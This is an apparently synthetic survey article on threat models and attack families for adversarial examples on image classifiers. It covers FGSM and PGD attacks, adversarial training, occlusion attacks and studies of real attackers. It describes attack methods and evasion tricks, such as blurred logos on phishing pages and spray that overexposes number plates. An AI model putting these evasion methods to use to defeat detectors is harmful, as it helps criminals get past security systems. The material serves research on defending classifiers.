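# Threat models and attack families for adversarial examples on image classifiers

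## What a threat model for an image classifier specifies

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as digits, animals, individual people's faces, or allowed and prohibited images. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled pictures. They can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on an adversarial example, which is a picture that somebody has prepared to make them fail.

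Researchers were already constructing adversarial examples for spam filters in 2004, according to NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute. The taxonomy credits two groups, one around Battista Biggio and the other around Christian Szegedy, with independently finding an effective way to compute them for neural networks in 2013. Much of the later work on attacks and defences is hard to compare, because the claim that a classifier "resists attack" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the attacker. A threat model sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge, starting image, permitted changes and number of attempts. As *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out, attack success rates mean something only under a defined threat model. Rates from two different threat models are not directly comparable.

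### From pixels to class scores

To the classifier a picture is a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a much-used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 32 pixels by 32, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, which programmers usually rescale from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. The network passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions and ends with one number per class, the logit $z_i$. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

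$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier outputs the class with the largest $p_i$. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on the correct class, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. An attacker can change the image to raise the same loss.

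This procedure does not require the network to use the same evidence a person would. A feature is any property of the image that the classifier uses as evidence for a class, such as an ear, a background colour or a faint texture that nobody would notice.

### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Early work on images used the narrow definition. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the term for inputs made by applying a small, deliberately worst-case change to an image from the dataset so that the model gets it wrong. NIST similarly describes an adversarial example as resembling the original sample by some measure of distance.

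The broad definition does not require an original image. Under it, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers this definition. He coined the term while helping to write Szegedy's paper. One of his examples is a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material". His family could tell that it was fruit and guessed apple. He looked for a setting strange enough to confuse the model and changed no pixels. He measures error against the correct answer rather than human perception, since people fall for illusions too. He also counts failed attempts, because otherwise every model would have an error rate of 100% on adversarial examples by definition.

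In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt the broad definition for security work, arguing that what matters about such an input is that an adversary supplied it. This definition also fits threat models best, because it lets the threat model specify how large a change may be, or whether there is an original image to change.

### Goal, knowledge and order of play

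An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the first condition as $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$ and the second as $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$, where $C(x)$ is the class that the classifier assigns to image $x$, $x^{adv}$ is the adversarial image, $y$ is the correct class, and $y^*$ is the class the attacker has picked. If a door has a face recognition camera, a person on a list of banned visitors only needs the system not to match their face to the list. In Goodfellow's example, an outsider trying to enter a secure building gains nothing from a random misidentification and has to pass for someone with access.

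A threat model specifies how much the attacker knows about the classifier. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, its weights and any defence the owner has added. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. A grey-box attacker has knowledge between these two, such as the architecture but not the weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists a no-box attacker, who cannot send the model any inputs. Researchers have used "black-box" for quite different amounts of access. Goodfellow objects to this and wants them to say whether the attacker knows the task, knows the learning algorithm and can send test inputs, and whether the model returns only a class or also the probabilities.

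Real attackers rarely have white-box access. Testers assume it anyway, partly because it permits the strongest attacks, which measure a defence most accurately, and partly because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret.

The number of queries an attacker can make matters most when the attacker has no access to the inside of the model. If the model returns scores, the attacker can make many small changes to the image and estimate from the scores which changes help. If it returns only a class, the attacker can still search along the boundary where the predicted class changes. NIST reports that recent attacks of this second kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Whether an attacker can make that many depends on the system. A paying customer of a cloud service may do so easily, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that a social media site might ban an account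 the first time it uploads something prohibited.

A threat model also specifies who supplies the starting image. In most published tests, the attacker must start from a random test set image. Choosing the image makes the attack easier. No classifier is perfect, so the attacker can find an image that the classifier already gets wrong and submit it repeatedly. Goodfellow and Gilmer and colleagues both call this the test set attack. A classifier with 93.6% accuracy gets about one in sixteen ordinary test images wrong, and the attacker could use any of them.

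The order of moves alone can decide the outcome. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples of it and train on them, and according to Goodfellow the defender usually wins. Text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites asked visitors to read, are an example. The website was the attacker, because it was trying to fool a classifier, and it had to show its puzzle first. Neural networks have been able to read such puzzles since 2013.

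If the defender goes first, the attacker can study the finished model and design an attack against its particular defence. This is called an adaptive attack, and it is much harder to withstand. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used adaptive attacks to break a series of proposed detectors of adversarial images. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented this episode, since the detectors may well have had some merit against an attacker who had to move first.

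Many real contests between attackers and defenders also go through repeated rounds. Spammers alter their images, the filter's owner retrains it, and the spammers alter their images again. A defender who can respond to each new attack within days has a different problem from one who must release a single model and never update it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for people who test defences, recommends stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.

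### Five action spaces

Threat models vary most in what they allow the attacker to do to the image. Gilmer and colleagues sort the possibilities into five action spaces, roughly from most to least restrictive.

Under the rule of indistinguishable perturbation, the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that a human could not detect by comparing it with the original. Goodfellow and colleagues gave what is still a good illustration. They changed the values in a photograph by 0.007 each, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet assigned it to a different class. (As a description of real attackers the rule is doubtful: Gilmer and colleagues found no deployed system whose attackers would be bound by it.)

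A content-preserving perturbation may be as visible as the attacker likes, provided the picture still shows what it showed before. For example, someone who wants to harass a person by posting a compromising photograph of them has to get it past a site's automatic filter. The attacker can add borders, crop the photograph or make its colours odd, but the victim must remain recognisable.

The remaining three spaces have no fixed original. For a non-suspicious input, the attacker may present anything that looks real to a human observer. In the example, there is again a list of banned visitors, but security guards now patrol who do not know the banned faces and watch for odd behaviour. A banned visitor can wear any disguise that looks like an ordinary, mostly uncovered face, even one that does not resemble their own.

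A content-constrained input must carry some payload but is otherwise unrestricted. In image spam, a familiar example, the sender composes a picture from scratch, using any lettering and clutter that will confuse the filter, as long as the advertisement remains legible. Any image that delivers the advertisement will do, whereas in the harassment case the attacker needs a picture of one specific person.

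With unconstrained input, the attacker can present anything to the classifier. For example, a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone through face recognition can hold up a mask, a print or a sculpted head, because nobody is watching and the object doesn't have to make sense.

Physical limits can apply on top of any of these. The thief has to show a physical object to the phone's camera, while the spammer can edit the image file directly.

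### The attack as a search problem

Once the threat model fixes the permitted changes, finding an adversarial example becomes a search. Write $S(x)$ for the set of images into which the attacker may turn $x$, and $L(\theta, x', y)$ for the loss of a classifier with weights $\theta$ on image $x'$ when the correct class is $y$. An untargeted attacker looks for

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

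that is, the permitted image on which the classifier does worst. Strictly speaking the attacker needs an error and not the largest possible loss, but the loss changes smoothly with the pixels and so gives the search something to climb. A targeted attacker lowers the loss for the desired class $y^*$ instead, or works on the logits. In a version due to Carlini and Wagner, which *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) sets out, the attacker minimises the gap between the highest logit among the other classes and the logit of the target class. Once that gap is negative the target class has won, and a further parameter sets by how much it should win.

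$S(x)$ could contain every rotation of the image $x$ by up to thirty degrees, or every version with a sticker somewhere on it. In most of the literature, it contains the norm-bounded perturbations of $x$, which are all images $x + \delta$ where the size of the change $\delta$, by a chosen distance measure, is below a limit $\varepsilon$.

Three measures of the distance between two images are common. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences), and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. These measures can give very different rankings of the same changes. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which is barely visible, gives an $L_0$ of 1,024, an $L_\infty$ of 0.031 and an $L_2$ of about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives an $L_0$ of 1, an $L_\infty$ of 1 and an $L_2$ of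 about 1.73. The two changes are almost the same size under $L_2$, but the first is much larger under $L_0$ and much smaller under $L_\infty$.

Goodfellow used the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset to argue for $L_\infty$. Leaving out the 1s, he found a 4 and a 9 that were only 2.83 apart by $L_2$, while random noise added to a 4 measured 4.8 without changing which digit it was. An $L_2$ limit large enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow a change of digit. By $L_\infty$, the noise measured 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits were 0.76 apart, so a limit between those values would allow the noise but not a change of digit. None of the measures tracks human vision closely, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledged in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large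 change by all three measures.

### Gradient search: FGSM and PGD

With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose a little. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights; here the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

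$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack changes every pixel value by exactly $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss. It uses only the sign of the gradient because an $L_\infty$ limit applies to each value separately, so changing one value by the full $\varepsilon$ doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

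The 2014 paper explains the large effect of such small steps by how changes add up in a weighted sum. If a sum has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, pushing each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays the same. With weights averaging 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, the shift is about 1 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 47 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. For a purely linear classifier, FGSM is the exact worst case. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error on FGSM examples at $\varepsilon$ = 0.25.

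It is less clear whether this also explains the failures of deep networks, although FGSM works as an attack either way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found substantial non-linearity even close to the starting image, and more of it in the FGSM direction than in random directions, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

If the loss surface bends, one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

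$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back into the permitted set if a step leaves it. For an $L_\infty$ limit, this means clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) began each run at a random point inside the set. To see how much the starting point mattered, they restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of five images, and the final losses were close together. Based on experiments, they conjectured but did not prove that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Testers have since tended to combine attacks, and the usual standard test is now AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attack methods.

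An attacker without access to the gradient can estimate it from queries, or run the whole search on a surrogate model and hope that the resulting image also fools the target model.

### Robust accuracy, attack success and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correctly classified images that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images after 20 steps of PGD with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255. If the attack never turned a wrong answer into a right one, its success rate was about 48%.

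The same network scored 56.1% under FGSM and 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, which searches the same set of permitted changes more thoroughly. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it. Certified accuracy provides a lower bound. It is the share of images for which a verification program proves that no permitted change alters the answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under AutoAttack can never fall below certified accuracy on the same images and permitted set.

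Robust accuracy also depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports robust accuracies of 46.95% at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255 for networks trained with PGD on CIFAR-10.

The networks in these examples owe their resistance to adversarial training, which means training on attacked images that the procedure makes afresh as it goes. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues the attacker's maximisation sits inside the defender's minimisation:

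$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

In adversarial training, the program runs the attack against the current weights for each batch of training images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method with FGSM on MNIST and cut one kind of network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%, because noise, unlike an attack, mostly cancels out in a weighted sum.

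The choice of inner attack matters a good deal. At larger $\varepsilon$, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM learned to handle the narrow set of images FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. One-step training takes much less computation, so people keep trying to make it reliable. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest one-step recipe avoided this kind of collapse in only half of its runs until the researchers added a safeguard. A multi-step method still scored higher, but took several times as much computation.

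Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related architecture and found that the adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the benchmark under $L_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy covers only those changes, not others such as rotating the picture or putting a sticker on it.

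### Three families of manipulation

A distance limit restricts how much the pixels may change, but not how the change affects the evidence in the picture. Grouping manipulations by their effect on that evidence is often more useful for thinking about realistic attackers. An attack family is a set of manipulations that change the image in the same way, and one working division has three families. Feature removal hides or destroys evidence for the true class, as when someone tapes over part of a sign. Feature addition inserts evidence for another class, or content that distracts from the true class. A linear transformation makes each new pixel value a fixed weighted sum of the old ones, sometimes plus a constant. This family includes blurring, brightness changes and, with suitable interpolation, rotation.

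The attack families overlap. For example, a sticker on a stop sign covers the letters beneath it and also adds a printed design. If the classifier then errs, a further test with a blank sticker may be needed to tell whether the covering or the design caused the error.

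## What attackers of deployed image classifiers want and do

People who attack a deployed classifier usually want something beyond the wrong label. A spammer wants people to read an advertisement, a pirate wants an audience for a boxing match, and the classifier stands in the way. Gilmer and colleagues went looking for systems that somebody would have a plausible reason to attack, and asked what that person would need to preserve and what they could get away with. They call the results sketches, since they did not claim to know all the facts about each system. Six of their cases involve pictures or video:

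| Case | Goal | Starting image | What must survive | Likely method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image spam | Get an advertisement past a mail filter | None; the spammer composes the picture | A legible message | Odd lettering and clutter |
| Pirated broadcast | Stream a pay-per-view match to people who have not paid | The broadcaster's footage | A match people can follow | Crop it, add a large background, or film a television screen |
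| Prohibited upload | Put objectionable content on a social media site | Any picture with that content; for harassment, a picture of one victim | The content, or the victim's identity | Large, obvious changes |
| Face recognition at a checkpoint | Enter a restricted area | The attacker's own face | A look that does not alarm the guards | A disguise that fools the guards as well |
| Number plate | Avoid a traffic fine | The car's own plate | A plate that looks normal to a police officer | A clear spray sold to overexpose photographs, or fake mud |
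| Road sign | Make a self-driving car crash | A sign at a junction the attacker picks | Very little | Knock the sign over or put a bag on it |

What an attacker can do to an image depends heavily on who will look at the result. The pirate's viewers are on the pirate's side and will tolerate ugly cropping as long as they can see the fight. People who come across a harassing photograph are neutral, and the checkpoint guard is an opponent.

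Some attacks proposed in the research literature are much less attractive when people can check the result. If a driver alters a number plate so subtly that only the camera misreads it, the error brings in a human reviewer who can still read the plate. The driver would do better to make the plate unreadable to people too. Other researchers had suggested altering a cheque so that a bank's machine reads a larger amount. Gilmer and colleagues reply that ordinary forgery would work better, because the bank will reverse the payment sooner if the picture of the cheque doesn't match the transaction. At a face-recognition checkpoint, a guard may compare the person with the photograph that the system has matched. Glasses that fool only the software would then fail, while a good prosthetic disguise might also fool the guard.

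### Whether any attacker needs an invisible change

Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that give the attacker a random image and allow only a small norm-bounded perturbation. None of the cases above restricts the attacker this way, and in 2018 the group looked for any system whose attackers would need to make an indistinguishable change but found none.

Subtlety can help an attacker, who may be able to deny having made a less noticeable change or keep using it for longer. But it is only a preference, and an attacker who cannot manage a subtle change can make an obvious one or start from a different picture. A defence that covers only small changes does not prevent either of these.

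Papers on defences often open with an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Preparing such a sign takes effort and expertise, and it may not work on the system in the car. Knocking the sign over takes neither, and it works in any light and from any angle. Carmakers already have to cope with signs that the wind has blown down, missing signs at junctions, and pedestrians in T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A sign classifier that resisted tiny changes but made more mistakes on ordinary signs would be of doubtful benefit.

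The argument rests on a search that found no counterexamples, so one good counterexample would weaken it, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that one may emerge. Even then, they would want researchers to study several kinds of attacker and focus mostly on those who threaten valuable systems.

### The test set attack and Goodfellow's dissent

Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking any threat model by asking whether the test set attack, which uses unaltered images, would be useful under it. All the defences they surveyed made some errors on ordinary images, so all were open to this attack unless the threat model excluded it. Many of the defences also raised the error rate on ordinary images, which made them easier to attack this way than the undefended model.

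They illustrate it with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. For fun, its users had been posting its mistakes on Twitter, where it had misidentified a dachshund in a hot dog costume, a granola bar and a traffic cone as hot dogs. Presumably none of these people had expertise in machine learning. The group then tried an only slightly more active attack on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, at that time the strongest defence on that dataset. They drew a line at a random angle across each digit and tried again if the network still classified it correctly. The median number of tries was six.

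How much the test set attack achieves depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a site can try one after another. A spammer whose advertisement gets through can send the same picture again until the owner retrains the filter. The pirate needs to show one particular match, so a misclassified picture of something else is no use.

Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed in it with his fellow authors. They held that a classifier that errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should only be easier to attack, and that a defence that raises the ordinary error rate should be considered to make a system less secure. Goodfellow answered that the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant. He argued that the frequency of errors matters in ordinary use, but for security he would ask whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it reliably,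 and use it against many different models. His example is FGSM, which produces one altered image for each original. Together these altered images occupy zero volume in the space of possible images, yet anyone can produce them and most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability.

One of the group's own results seems to me to favour his side, though they cite it to show how hard it is to secure a model. On an artificial dataset, a model's ordinary error rate was below one in 100 million, so submitting random images would be hopeless, yet an attacker could reliably find errors.

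Goodfellow would choose between a standard model and a defended one by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Write $a_0$ and $r_0$ for the standard model's accuracy on clean and on attacked images, and $a_1$ and $r_1$ for the defended model's. If attackers supply a share $q$ of the images, a model's overall accuracy is $(1-q)a + qr$, and the defended model comes out ahead when

$$q > \frac{a_0 - a_1}{(a_0 - a_1) + (r_1 - r_0)}$$

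A defence that lowers clean accuracy by 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by 45 points is therefore worthwhile if attackers supply more than a tenth of the images. The paper puts this break-even share at 7.1% for a defence called adversarial logit pairing, against an attacker who takes ten gradient steps under an $L_\infty$ limit. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. It also uses a measured robust accuracy, which a stronger attack on the defended model would lower, raising the break-even share.

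### A research problem and a threat

Catherine Olsson's *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) distinguishes showing that a system is unsafe from identifying a real-world threat, which papers on adversarial examples tend to conflate. Olsson thinks the subject is well worth studying, but finds most of the usual reasons for worry "overly literal". Small perturbations are a proof of concept. If a system's safety depends on its classifier never making an obvious mistake, their existence shows that the system is unsafe, even if nobody would ever want to use one. To call the same perturbation a real-world threat, one has to name somebody with a reason to prefer it over the alternatives.

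Carlini makes a similar point in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He says that nobody is going to make a classifier label a cat as guacamole, as one demonstration did, but that the demonstration points to something fundamental about all machine learning models. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended norm-bounded perturbations in their 2014 paper as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem, hoping its solution would carry over to other problems. On that reading, the mistake came later, when defence papers presented the toy problem as a security concern.

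### What practitioners say about access

Gilmer and colleagues relied on reasoning to work out what attackers can do. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked people who build AI systems. They ran an anonymous 43-question survey between April and July 2023, recruiting through social media, professional Slack groups and direct messages on LinkedIn, and received 271 responses, 201 of them complete. Each respondent described one AI project, including who outside the company could see its training data, weights and outputs, and how many inputs an outsider could submit.

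Only 4.1% of respondents described a system that outsiders could attack with white-box knowledge. Dropping the requirement for access to the model itself raised the figure to 34.6%. A quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access.

The researchers then compared the number of queries that practitioners allow with the number that published black-box attacks need, using an existing comparison of such attacks:

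| Number of queries | Attack papers needing this many | Practitioners allowing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% of practitioners did not answer. Most attack papers use a number of queries that hardly any practitioner reported, because real systems tend to allow either almost no queries or unlimited queries. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes too much in the attacker's favor, and they recommend work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

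The mismatch is slightly smaller than it looks in the table, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. The lower rows together show that between 24% and 29% of the systems allow enough queries for an attack in the most-studied range. Another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but not see any outputs, so an attacker has to prepare the image on another model without knowing whether it will fool the target.

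These figures describe AI projects in general. More than half the respondents reported inputs of 10 to 1,000 features, fewer than the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so many of the projects probably did not involve photographs. The sample leans towards Europe and North America. Respondents could report only the channels they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues say the real exposure may be higher.

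Practitioners often don't regard adversarial examples as their problem. Presenting *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), Grosse listed reasons people gave in an earlier survey: they control access to the data, the attack makes no sense for their use case, or they doubt that there is an attacker. The first two can be good reasons if they are true, while the third depends on what anybody has seen attackers do.

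### Evidence from a phishing detector in use

Some of the best evidence on what attackers do comes from phishing, where criminals build a fake login page that imitates a well-known company's. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning to judge what a page looks like. They reported at a conference in 2023 that in July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which went to human experts.

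The great majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined 100 of the rest and tried to infer how each had got past the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) reproduce the counts in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* Of the 100 pages, 25 styled the company's name differently, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping, 16 left out the company's name, 13 left out its logo, 11 stretched the logo, 8 used background patterns and 3 used masking. Some pages combined several of these techniques. The techniques are old and take little effort, and they cover all three families of manipulation: a missing logo removes evidence, a background pattern adds distracting content, and a blur is a linear transformation.

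The counts are guesses about motive, as both research teams acknowledge. A blurry logo may be an attempt to evade the detector or a bad copy. Yuan and colleagues also had no access to the detector, so they could not check whether the blur made it fail. They describe the 9,000 pages as missed by the detector, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues say it was uncertain about them.

A phishing page has to fool the victim as well as the detector, which limits how the attacker can change it. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 470 people in two equal groups, each of whom judged 15 screenshots. One group saw ordinary phishing pages among legitimate ones and recognised 51% of them as phishing. The other group saw pages designed to evade detectors and recognised 63% of those that came from real criminals. All the participants knew that the study was about phishing, so people browsing normally would probably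 do worse.

The evasive pages from real criminals were therefore somewhat less convincing to people, though the altered logo may not have been the reason. Only 9% of the comments on them mentioned the logo, while 22% mentioned the text. The researchers also made their own evasive pages. People caught 85% of the pages with added typing errors. They caught pages with the whole background image replaced about as often as ordinary phishing pages, and just three of the 89 comments mentioned the background. People noticed the typing errors more, even though a new background is a far larger change by any pixel distance. The detector that these pages evaded works from a page's code, so this part of the study concerns only human perception.

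### What an attack costs

Attackers choose methods by cost, which researchers have mostly estimated by counting queries. In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing and used no attack algorithm. The third-place method might well have been better for a criminal who pays for labour and gets queries almost free.

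Attackers also have to get past the whole system, and the classifier may be a small part of it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The first layers, which may not use machine learning, block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of slightly different queries. The detector uses deep learning mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system does not respond immediately, and attackers may never learn whether a model has examined what they sent, which makes it hard to search for a weakness step by step.

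Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, says in a comment quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that optimising an adversarial example is cheap, but building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark is expensive. If he is right, the mathematics is not holding criminals back, and they might quickly start using adversarial examples if somebody sold them such a tool.

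Academic papers rarely report how much money or working time an attack takes. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 on attacks against machine learning. Three of those gave a cost in money, and none reported the attacker's working time.

### Attacks in use, demonstrations, and what goes unrecorded

People use image spam, re-cropped broadcasts and phishing pages with doctored logos to make money. Most of the famous attacks on image classifiers, however, are demonstrations by researchers, including the stickers that fool road sign classifiers, the tests on commercial sign readers and the 2026 audit of moderation services. A demonstration on a real product shows that an attack is possible, but not that anybody wants to carry it out.

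Published lists often mix the two. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. One of the paper's categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes against live systems, where it is unclear who else would attempt them. Another covers attacks that would not achieve a real attacker's goal.

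The record also has gaps because an attack enters it only if somebody notices the failure, recognises it as deliberate and reports it. The methods that work best are the least likely to be noticed. For example, if the 9,000 pages in the phishing data were those on which the detector was uncertain, they would not include any page that it confidently classified as harmless, which is the result a skilled attacker using gradients would aim for. Visible tricks such as blurred logos are also easier to spot afterwards than a faint pattern across the whole page.

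Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence that real attackers compute gradients, but add that they could not have proved it if some did, because that would require knowing how the attacker made the page. They call for forensic methods that could determine this. Their search of the incident database dates from 2022 and does not cover later years. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still says that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this and reports no new search.

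## Attacks that remove evidence from the image

An attacker can cause a misclassification by hiding evidence for the right class, for instance with fake mud on a number plate. The attacker does not have to add evidence for a particular wrong class, because the classifier has to output something even without evidence for the right one.

Most experiments model removal as a cover over part of the picture. Write $x$ for the original image, $c$ for the fill, and $m$ for a mask that is 1 on covered pixels and 0 elsewhere. The new image is

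$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot c$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask can also take values between 0 and 1. *OccRob* (2023), which is about formally verifying networks against occlusion, allows for covers whose edges fall between two pixels, so that a pixel at the edge is only partly covered. An $L_\infty$ limit makes little sense here, because a covered pixel can change by almost the full range however small the cover is. Experimenters usually limit or report the covered area instead.

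### The fill

Experimenters want to fill the removed region with something that adds no evidence of its own. Plain grey or black is the simplest choice. A blurred copy of the region keeps its average colour but loses its detail, while a plausible background makes the region look as if nothing had been there.

No colour or texture used to cover part of an image is entirely neutral. *OASIC* (2026) found that textured covers lowered accuracy far more than uniform grey ones in fine-grained classification, where the classes look much alike. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) laid identical stripes over 80 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes, and changed only the stripes' colour, using black, a colour from the object, or a colour from the surrounding scene. Older convolutional networks, which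 apply the same small filters all over the image, did worst with black. People and most transformers, which cut the image into patches and let each patch draw on all the others, did worst with the scene colour. Compared with a test that uses camouflage colours, one that uses only black covers could therefore make a convolutional network look weaker and a transformer look stronger.

### Searching for the worst place to cover

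The attacker can choose the cover's position, shape and area. If the shape and area are fixed, trying every position is straightforward. For a square image with sides of $N$ pixels and a square block with sides of $b$, moved $s$ pixels at a time, the number of positions is

$$\left( \left\lfloor \frac{N-b}{s} \right\rfloor + 1 \right)^2$$

An attacker can slide a 50 by 50 pixel block across a 224 by 224 image in steps of 10 pixels. The block covers about 5% of the image and can start anywhere from pixel 0 to pixel 170 in each direction, which gives 18 × 18 = 324 positions. The attacker needs at most 324 queries and only has to see the predicted class, since the search can stop at the first error. About a quarter of the systems in the survey by Grosse and colleagues would allow that many queries.

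Finer searches soon become expensive. With a stride of one pixel there are 30,625 positions, and two blocks at the original stride can form 52,326 pairs. (The same formula gives the 22 by 22 positions that *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) counts for a 7 by 7 block on a 28 by 28 image, where the defender does the covering.)

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) uses this kind of exhaustive search to place a grey rectangle where it raises the loss most, with a stride of 5 for faces and 2 for traffic signs. Adversarial training would have to repeat the search for every batch of images. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes a white-box shortcut that adds up the size of the gradient inside each possible rectangle, keeps the few with the highest totals, and runs the network only on those.

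### How little an attacker has to cover

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, let the size and shape vary as well. They trained a small network, the agent, to pick the corners of three grey rectangles one after another. The agent earned a reward for lowering the probability of the true class and paid a penalty for the area it covered. It needed the target's scores but not its weights. The researchers ran the attack on 1,000 random ImageNet images, with up to 10,000 queries for each:

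| Convolutional network | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Average area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 6.57% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 6.87% |
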